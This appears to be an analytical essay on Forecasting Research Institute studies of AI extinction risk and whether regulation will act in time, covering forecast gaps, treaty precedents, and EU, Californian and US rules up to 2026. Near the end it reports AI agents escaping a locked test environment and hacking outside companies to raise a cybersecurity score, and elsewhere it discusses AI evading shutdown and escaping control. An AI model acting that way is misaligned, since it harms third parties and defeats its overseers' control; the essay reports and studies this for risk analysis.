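# Will regulation catch dangerous AI in time? The superforecasters' argument and its critics

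## The two studies and the gap between forecasters and experts

Estimates of how dangerous artificial intelligence will become differ enormously, even among people who have spent months on the question. Much of the evidence on this comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group run by the economist Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In 2022 FRI held a tournament in which subject specialists and skilled generalist forecasters estimated the chance that AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers would kill a large part or all of humanity by 2100. The generalists gave much lower figures for AI than the AI specialists did. One reason participants gave for low figures was that they expected regulation to reduce the risk. How convincing that reason is depends partly on who gave it and how FRI collected their views.

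### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-run political and economic questions such as foreign election results or the price of gold. The other 80 were experts on AI, biological threats, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, swaps these two totals, which must be a mistake, since 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions. Only 29 or 30 AI experts answered them, so the expert medians on AI come from a small group.

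Karger described the procedure to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage FRI merged the teams, so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the last stage each team looked at other teams' forecasts and revised again. At every stage people wrote rationales for their probabilities, and teammates voted on whose explanations had helped most, with cash prizes for the winners. Participants wrote more than five million words of argument in total.

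Paying people for accuracy is harder when the answer is decades away. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had warned that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to the subject because feedback is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Forecasters also couldn't be paid after an extinction they had correctly predicted. For short-run questions, FRI set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030. It scored these questions with a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which someone who believes the chance is 30% does best, on average, by answering 30%. For later dates, it used reciprocal scoring, in which each forecaster gave a personal estimate and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Forecasters scored higher the closer these predictions were to the groups' actual answers.

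The idea is that a person's best guess at a careful, well-informed group's answer should be close to their best guess at the truth. Karger and his co-workers had tested this on 1,500 members of the public, split into three equal groups, using questions that resolved quickly. People with no incentive did worst. Those paid for accuracy and those who had to predict superforecasters' answers did about equally well. It is unknown whether the method still works for questions about the year 2100. The XPT's headline medians are the participants' personal estimates, for which FRI paid nothing.

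In both groups, people with higher reciprocal scores, meaning they were better at predicting others' answers, tended to see less risk, which seems to favor the low estimates. The top-scoring fifth of superforecasters, 16 people, put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%. The top-scoring fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%, but that group had only five members. Hadshar also points out that the superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so their advantage may have come from knowing their colleagues.

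### How far apart the groups were

The XPT defined AI extinction as AI wiping out humanity or cutting the world population below 5,000. An AI catastrophe meant AI causing the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Hadshar gives these medians:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
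| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

For 2100, the experts' extinction figure is about eight times the superforecasters', and their catastrophe figure is between five and six times as high. In percentage points, however, the catastrophe gap is much larger, at almost ten points against 2.6 for extinction. Karger thinks ratios matter to someone multiplying a probability by a cost, and percentage points to someone trying to push a risk below some threshold.

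The superforecasters took the risk from AI seriously. They thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction by 2100, although they ranked nuclear war higher as a cause of catastrophe. When FRI asked where an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers should go, both they and the experts gave AI the largest share.

The experts were not more pessimistic than the superforecasters about everything. The two groups gave virtually identical probabilities, around 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, for which there is something like a historical base rate. They also differed less than one might expect on how fast AI would progress. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, which FRI defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060.

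A survey after the tournament gives a better test of whether timing explains the gap. FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070, meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound transformation. This raised the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because only some participants answered the survey.) The experts still saw six times the risk, so most of the dispute is about what happens once such systems exist, including whether regulators would step in.

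Four months of discussion changed little overall, but on AI extinction the experts' median fell from 6% in the first, private stage to 3% at the end, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but both medians fell, so the superforecasters did not move toward the experts. Karger was reluctant to credit persuasion, since news about AI safety during those months could also have reassured the experts. In the journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude that neither side materially moved the other. They suspect that people looked for confirming evidence when there was less risk of embarrassing feedback. They also note that the strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.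 That is a reason for some caution about the high estimates, though it doesn't show that the low ones are right. On the questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

### The 2023 follow-up

In April and May 2023 FRI tried again with fewer people and a single topic. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the study in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an "adversarial collaboration", a format in which opponents must state each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. They recruited 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put AI extinction below 1% in the XPT. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, who were AI safety researchers and generalists with knowledge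 of AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study, recommended or approved the concerned participants.

The project lasted eight weeks. The median skeptic worked on it for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The skeptics had extra reading on the case for AI risk, and most attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks each participant had a one-on-one video call, usually moderated, with someone from the other side, and each had to summarize the other's position. Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would be expected to change someone's estimate of the risk.

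The central question this time was whether an existential catastrophe would occur by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined that as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year. This is wider than the XPT's definition of extinction, so the two sets of numbers are not strictly comparable.

The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public were starting to take notice of AI after the release of GPT-4, a development outside the study. The two groups' final estimates still did not overlap. The highest among the skeptics was 2%, and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%.

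Some of the disagreement might have been about whether a few people would survive somewhere remote, since many skeptics stressed how hard it is to kill everyone. FRI therefore asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The skeptics' median rose to 1% and the concerned group's to 32%, so the ratio between them narrowed considerably, but most of the disagreement remained.

The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer horizon. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, of AI causing extinction, halving the population or driving human well-being very low. But when FRI asked by what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer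 was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, which would give governments about four more centuries to act.

### Criticisms of the samples

Effort in the XPT was uneven. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, then waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the details had faded. Another, Peter McCluskey, wrote that he had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. FRI says its sample included well-published AI researchers from leading academic and industrial laboratories, but a participant on one team would not necessarily have met them. Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, told Rodriguez and Harris that some were excellent and others resembled two ten-year-olds arguing. He defended the study by saying that earlier studies had got less engagement from their experts and that any study can be accused of getting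 too little. Both points are fair, but they don't show what effect better arguments would have had.

Experts also dropped out much more often than superforecasters, at rates of 51% and 19% according to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Karger conceded that this was a big problem for measuring changes of mind. He worried less about the final medians, because those who stayed had barely changed their forecasts. His argument is weaker for AI extinction, the topic where the experts' median halved.

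The experts may not have been representative of their field. Many had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long treated AI risk as a major concern. About 42% of the experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, against 9% of the superforecasters. Tetlock's team had advertised for participants on the movement's forum, in *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*. The expert median may therefore reflect the movement's outlook as well as professional knowledge. Karger called the experts a convenience sample and said he would rather have drawn them from a well-defined population, though he was somewhat reassured that their estimates resembled those in earlier expert surveys. Selection may have affected the superforecasters as well. Three declined to join because they thought the risks were not real,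 and their absence probably raised that group's figures slightly. The follow-up did not fix the selection problem among the experts, because it deliberately recruited its concerned members through the same effective altruism circles to get the best advocates.

Published estimates may also have influenced the answers. The philosopher Toby Ord had put existential risk from AI over the coming century at 10%. Karger remembered an expert who simply cited Ord's book, and a superforecaster who replied that this was one philosopher's opinion. In a separate survey, the public put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at 2% when asked in percentages. When FRI then showed the same people the odds of various rare events, their median fell to one in 30 million, a drop by a factor of about 600,000. Some of them would pick whatever was the lowest number on offer. An FRI employee, replying to readers of the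 announcement in a personal capacity, thought that experts with settled views and superforecasters used to probabilities would be less susceptible. That seems likely, but even a far smaller effect would matter for figures like 0.38% and 3%. As of September 2024, FRI had not run the test on either group. Both groups answered in the same format, so the format alone cannot explain the gap between them, but the absolute levels of their estimates deserve little trust.

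The blogger Scott Alexander offered a simpler explanation for the stalemate. He suggested that many participants had not really encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion among a dozen other questions was too little to absorb them. The follow-up partly tested this idea. In a closing survey, each side listed the other's best arguments largely as the other side had written them, but the estimates stayed where they were. Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" against the explanation, which seems about right, since the skeptics had plainly encountered the arguments by then. But FRI had chosen these 11 skeptics for their low estimates after one long debate on the subject, so their steadiness is weaker evidence of how superforecasters in general would respond to the same 80 hours. Rosenberg and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement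 to longer-run expectations about how soon AI will far exceed human abilities, how often it will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how adequately society will respond.

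## The argument that governments will act, and the replies

The expectation that society will respond in time takes up only a few lines of the XPT's published record. Hadshar sorts the participants' arguments about AI risk into six groups and treats two as central: whether advanced AI will arrive by the dates in question, and whether it could feasibly kill people on that scale. Regulation appears in the last group, on whether humans would give power to advanced AI. The argument there for lower risk is one line, that regulation will reduce the danger, and the opposing line is that it will not.

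Team 337 reported that its optimists thought "regulation and control would develop if/when AI become a risk". When discussing catastrophe rather than extinction, the team thought it possible and perhaps likely that laws and technical guardrails would limit the danger as AI matured. A member of Team 341 suggested that the countries where most AGI researchers want to live could pass laws to discourage risky research and steer it in safer directions.

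Superforecasters and experts shared teams by the later stages, and the quotations don't identify who held which view. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the less concerned participants were more confident that regulation, collective action or other decisions would keep people from using risky systems. Some also expected regulation or limits on data use to slow AI progress itself. This is weak evidence that superforecasters were counting on international coordination, because Karger was describing the less concerned participants in general, and collective action need not mean a treaty. He also warned that FRI's staff had condensed the arguments from about a million words. A short entry in the summary therefore doesn't prove that few people held the view.

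Nobody measured how much this reason lowered the forecasts. The XPT had no conditional questions about AI extinction, and the survey afterwards asked what would happen if AGI or very fast economic growth arrived, not if regulation failed. The closest evidence comes from two concerned participants in the 2023 follow-up. One went from 21% to 18%, and told Rosenberg and colleagues that the main reason was thinking harder about regulation, which had barely figured in the participant's original model. The other went from 60% to 30%, partly because a coordinated slowdown had come to seem more likely. Two people are too few to establish the size of the effect, and skeptics may rely on regulation more heavily. Still, even halving a forecast would explain only a small part of an eightfold gap.

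The follow-up also asked about a future in which someone develops powerful AI but nobody deploys it widely. The skeptics' median probability for this outcome by 2100 was 20.4%, and the concerned group's was 4%. Karger interprets the gap as a disagreement about whether humans can coordinate, but the question also covered prohibitive costs and any other reason for holding back. A one-in-five chance of restraint would remove only about a fifth of the risk, unless people held back mainly in the futures where AI was most dangerous. Most of the skeptics' confidence must therefore come from elsewhere, including an expectation that people will deploy powerful AI and keep it under control.

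### What has to happen

No participant quoted in either study set the argument out in full. For regulation to prevent extinction, roughly five things have to happen:

1. Signs of danger appear early, through accidents, misuse or tests, while the harm is still limited.
2. Governments notice the signs and take them seriously.
3. They pass rules that reduce the danger, and enforce them.
4. The rules reach every developer able to build a dangerous system.
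5. All of this happens before any AI system is capable of causing extinction.

FRI asked the concerned group to summarize the skeptics' best arguments, and their summary included the clearest statement that danger will be noticeable early. One member wrote that "dangers will be apparent before they reach critical levels and can be addressed then". Another described a period of trial and error before anyone built an AI that could defeat humanity. In their own list, the skeptics put more weight on safeguards. One expected testing, security and restrictions to come before superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Another complained that AI experts "understate the merit of very good but not perfect guardrails".

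The point about imperfect guardrails is a good one if extinction requires a long series of failures, as many skeptics believed. A rule that some developers evade can still delay a dangerous project, make it more expensive or expose it to discovery. Regulation can also prevent extinction even if it comes very late. The skeptics described one future in which AI causes a collapse of civilization, humanity recovers, and people then either control AI or stop developing it. A government that acted only after a tenth of humanity had died would already have failed to prevent a catastrophe, as the XPT defines it. The argument therefore supports the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction better than their 2.13% estimate for catastrophe. It gives little reassurance if the disaster is losing control to an AI that governments can no longer switch off.

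Some participants thought that people would keep AI away from critical systems even without new laws. Team 344 saw no reason to give AI control of nuclear weapons, because unavoidable delays in nuclear warfare mean that faster decisions would bring no benefit, while a misread sensor could be disastrous. Team 338 recorded the view that a human would always remain in the loop, along with the reply that militaries want to respond faster to a suspected attack and will be tempted to use AI for it. Team 339 expected people to hand over responsibility for efficiency and convenience. Caution seems most likely with nuclear weapons, where the danger is obvious. It seems less likely in finance, energy or food supply, where each transfer of control may look harmless and save money.

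### Whether there will be time

Several XPT teams doubted that governments would have long enough to act. Team 336 suggested that developers might unexpectedly get AGI by making a model four times larger, leaving companies and society unprepared. Others described a feedback loop in which AI becomes good enough at AI research to speed up its own improvement. Whether governments act in time depends on the regulatory lag, the time between a danger becoming visible and an enforced rule that reduces it. With a five-year lag, a rule would arrive in time for a danger that takes twenty years to mature but too late for one that takes two.

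The skeptics answered that technology also takes time to have an effect, because businesses take years to adopt new tools, robots remain unreliable, and many uncommon but important tasks may still need humans after AI can do most cognitive work. One concerned participant called the delay in integrating AI into the economy the most interesting point the skeptics had made. The delay is less reassuring when a developer uses AI inside its own laboratory, where a system can speed up research before the rest of the economy adopts it.

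Forecasts of slow AI progress also tend to make regulation look easier, so underestimating the speed of progress can lead forecasters to overestimate how well regulation will work. The XPT superforecasters' median year for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. A mathematics contest is weak evidence about how soon AI could kill everyone, but the result is a reason to be wary of assuming that governments have decades.

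Governments might also see the evidence and discount it. Team 337 suggested that people would dismiss the threat because it was strange, and that more immediate dangers such as cancer and car accidents would leave them little attention for a collective one. Even the skeptics mostly found theoretical arguments for AI risk unpersuasive and said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them. If legislators think the same way, they will wait for a demonstration, and regulation will catch the danger only if that demonstration comes early enough for them to act.

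FRI asked participants about one such demonstration, in which evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. One skeptic thought the finding would probably lead people to step up work on guardrails. A concerned participant said it would make them slightly less worried, because it would show that the tests worked. Another thought it would make an adequate policy response more likely but would also mean that dangerous AI was closer, and didn't know which effect was larger. That uncertainty seems right, because a warning helps only if it speeds up the response by more than it shortens the time available.

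### Racing and the developers that rules miss

Even governments that understand the danger may not want to slow down. Participants in both studies cited profit, and the concerned group added political and academic incentives to keep improving AI whether or not it was safe. One of them argued that coordination becomes harder if people expect AGI to have a very large economic impact, because access to the best models becomes a strategic advantage. This is a serious problem for the idea that regulation will arrive once AI becomes powerful enough to worry about, because the evidence that makes AI look dangerous also makes it look valuable.

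Even if two rival countries would both prefer that neither rushes, each may still rush if it fears the other will, because a country that holds back alone gives up the lead and leaves much of the danger in place. The skeptics understood this objection. One of them summarized the concerned group's case as "Even if humans could deploy AGI safely, they won't (because they aren't)."

However, a government has less reason to race if it expects an unsafe system to destroy its own population along with everyone else's. Each country then has a selfish reason to stop, and the difficulty is mainly getting governments to believe in the danger and trust each other. The race is most dangerous while governments agree that AI is powerful but disagree about whether it is deadly, and that stage could last a long time.

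Regulation might also fail to cover every developer. Team 341 recorded the worry that "all it takes is one careless actor" to build a catastrophic AI. The same team's idea of passing laws where researchers want to live is a partial answer, because rules in a few countries could affect a large share of the field while the necessary skills remained scarce. Those rules would matter less once the skills had spread. Team 336 argued instead that an AI trying to gain control of chip supplies, mines and robot factories would face the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China and other powers. On that view, one careless developer is not enough to cause a catastrophe, because the resulting AI would also have to defeat everyone trying to stop it. The disagreement then depends on how capable the AI is when it first escapes control.

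Governments may also be a source of the danger. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that the current trajectory will likely lead to catastrophe. They list four sources of risk: failure to control powerful AI, misuse by rogue actors, war between great powers, and authoritarian lock-in. States would be the main actors in great-power war and usually in authoritarian lock-in. Rules that bind companies but exempt military and intelligence programs would leave much of that risk unaddressed.

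Team 337 reported that its pessimists "did not seem to think that regulation was possible". This is too strong as a general claim, because governments have restricted dangerous technologies before.

### Two earlier treaties

The optimists' best precedent for governments acting in time is the Montreal Protocol, the agreement to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the protocol two years later. They then tightened it repeatedly, and every member of the United Nations joined. Countries have since eliminated about 99% of the chemicals it controls.

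Several conditions made this easier than regulating AI is likely to be. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and substitutes were available. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out and helped poorer members pay for the change. CFCs gave no country a military advantage. Thirteen years passed between the first warning and the treaty, which was acceptable because the damage built up slowly. The protocol could also survive cheating. When emissions of one banned CFC rose after 2012, scientists detected the increase in the atmosphere and traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions later fell. Years of violations delayed the ozone layer's recovery but did not prevent it, whereas a treaty that worked this well would not be good enough if a single violation could be fatal.

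The Biological Weapons Convention is a less reassuring case. It opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, banning the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it included no inspection system. The Soviet Union helped found the treaty and then secretly expanded its weapons program. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The leak was a warning, but Soviet officials concealed its cause by blaming contaminated meat, and Russia's president admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. Negotiations on a system for checking compliance collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, and the treaty still has no inspections. No country has fought a large biological war since the ban, though the ban may be only part of the reason, because such weapons are hard to control and can harm the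 side that uses them.

AI has features of both cases. The largest training runs need scarce chips and big data centers, which are easier to find than a hidden laboratory. But AI is militarily useful, and a finished model is easy to copy. The precedents show that regulation is possible, but not that it would be fast or complete enough. People may also read the same history differently. Karger suggested that those who worry about AI may also believe that the Cold War came close to nuclear catastrophe, while skeptics may believe it didn't, though he had not tested this. The historical record also can't include a danger that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to study it.

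### How much of the gap is about timing

Doubts about when AGI will arrive explain only part of the gap. When both groups assumed AGI by 2070 in a survey after the tournament, the experts' estimate of the risk was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. Hadshar also reports answers that assume a later date, or that assume instead that the world economy grows by more than 15% in a single year.

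| Assumed to happen by 2070 | Extinction by | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| AGI | 2200 | 3% | 7% |
| Growth above 15% in a year | 2100 | 1% | 3% |
| Growth above 15% in a year | 2200 | 3% | 5% |

Extending the forecast by a century tripled the superforecasters' figure in both cases. Under the AGI assumption, it raised the experts' figure by only a sixth, so the experts placed most of the danger within a few decades of AGI, when governments would have had the least time to adapt. Superforecasters seem to have expected any disaster to develop more slowly. Even after AGI arrives, then, it still matters how quickly danger follows.

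The survey can't show how much of the remaining gap is about regulation, because the gap also reflects disagreements about whether AI would develop harmful goals and whether it could kill everyone. The answers come from 78 superforecasters and only 23 experts. Unlike the tournament's questions, the conditional questions did not specify that AI had to be the cause.

### Why the steps can't be treated separately

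Several skeptics argued that extinction was unlikely because many separate things would have to go wrong. One concerned participant replied that survival also requires many things to go right. Multiplying probabilities along a chain of events is sensible, but each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. An invented example shows how large the error from ignoring those steps can be. Suppose AI progress is either slow or fast, and extinction happens only if regulation fails and the failure proves fatal.

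| Invented case | Chance of this case | Regulation fails | Failure is fatal | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 80% | 5% | 1% | 0.04% |
| Fast progress | 20% | 60% | 20% | 2.40% |

The total risk is 2.44%, but a forecaster who multiplied averages would get 0.77%, less than a third of that. Regulation fails 16% of the time on average (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60%), and the average chance that a failure would be fatal is 4.8% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20%). The 4.8% is too low because it gives the slow case a weight of 80%, although three-quarters of failures happen in the fast case. With the correct weights, the chance that a failure is fatal is 15.25%, and 16% of 15.25% is 2.44%.

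Better regulation under slow progress, the likelier case, would barely reduce the total risk. Halving the failure rate in that case lowers the total only to 2.42%, whereas halving it under fast progress lowers the total to 1.24%. A forecaster could therefore be right that governments usually control new technologies and still greatly underestimate the risk.

The error can also overstate the risk. Suppose regulation failed 18.75% of the time under slow progress and only 5% under fast progress. The averages would still be 16% and 4.8%, but the true risk would be 0.35%. That could happen if a frightening system provoked a much stronger response than a mildly worrying one, which is roughly what Team 337's optimists expected. The objections about speed and racing suggest the opposite, because the most dangerous systems may also arrive with the least warning and be the ones rival governments most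 want.

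## How the argument's assumptions have fared

The optimists' argument assumes that AI will advance slowly enough for laws to keep up, and that governments will respond as the danger grows. Four years after the XPT, there is some evidence on both points. AI has advanced faster than either group of forecasters expected, and governments have so far given it attention but set few binding limits.

### AI progress against the forecasts

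Of the XPT's 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. They concerned bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, and AI progress, including benchmark results. On these questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose scores were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's.

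However, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple methods: assuming that nothing would change, and extending the current trend. Both methods did well partly because many questions were about rare events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but the medians still didn't beat extending the trend.

The groups were less equal on AI. The table gives the probability that each had assigned to results AI systems went on to achieve.

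| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions on long passages of text) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad gold came ten years before the superforecasters' median date and five years before the experts'. The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios favors the experts by about 65 to 1, but that treats the results as independent, and the same improvements in language models probably produced most of them. A ratio between two and four is a fairer measure of how much better the experts did, though both groups misjudged the subject.

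General pessimism about technology doesn't explain the error, because both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

The most accurate forecasters disagreed about the long-run danger, and the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of existential risk were all close to zero. The superforecasters' poor record on AI benchmarks therefore doesn't show that their 0.38% estimate of extinction risk is too low, but their general reputation for accuracy is no longer much of a reason to prefer it to the experts' 3%. The resolved questions also covered only what AI could do, not how governments would react, so they test only half of the argument about regulation.

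Newer forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, though by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had joined an FRI forecasting panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel predicted. The score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

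Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue and AI's progress in mathematics. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, who had publicly argued for short timelines, chose which forecasts to discuss, so the sample is not neutral, but the errors are large and mostly in the same direction.

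One of the skeptics' predictions has held up. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't had one. This supports the view that businesses take years to absorb new technology. It does less to support the argument about regulation, because legislators tend to react to layoffs, accidents and other things their voters notice. If AI improves greatly in laboratories while ordinary life stays the same, political pressure to regulate it may come late.

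### What the first laws can stop

The European Union has the strongest binding rules. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, began to apply a year later. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses such a risk. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

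The power to withdraw a model is real but has gaps. The Act's duties apply mainly to models that companies place on the European market, so they may not cover a system that a developer uses only in its own laboratory. The Act also exempts military and national security uses. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the separate rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The proposal left the core duties for general-purpose models in place.

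California's law took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use. It also protects whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives no official the power to block a model for being dangerous. In 2024, the governor vetoed an earlier bill that would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's law, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, resembles California's but requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

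These dates give a rough measure of the regulatory lag. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and lawmakers added most of the rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Commission gained the power to enforce those rules three years and eight months after the release. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that over about the same length of time, AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The lag is quite short for a law covering 27 countries, but long for a technology that changes this quickly.

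### Testing in the United States

The United States has moved both toward and away from requiring developers to test advanced AI. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and in December 2025 he told the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress has not passed a general testing requirement.

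Instead, there is a voluntary accord, which Trump and six AI companies signed on September 29, 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes it as "morally binding", with room for federal legislation later. On the same occasion, the vice president said that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

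An accord like this can still improve safety if the signatories would be embarrassed to break it. But the careless developers people worried about were those that don't sign, or that sign and then fall behind a rival, and a voluntary promise is weakest in those cases.

### The 2026 dispute over pacing

The argument depends on a warning arriving while the harm is still limited, and one arrived in July 2026. OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its model training.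 Altman later said that AI development might have to be paced to give society time to adapt.

A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on its first day, including Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By the next day it had more than 1,200. The signatories wanted the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying the need might come "at some point in the future".

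By September the requests had become more urgent. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But two days later Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, judged agreement on federal rules "almost unimaginable this year", and PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the companies' warnings as running into political intransigence.

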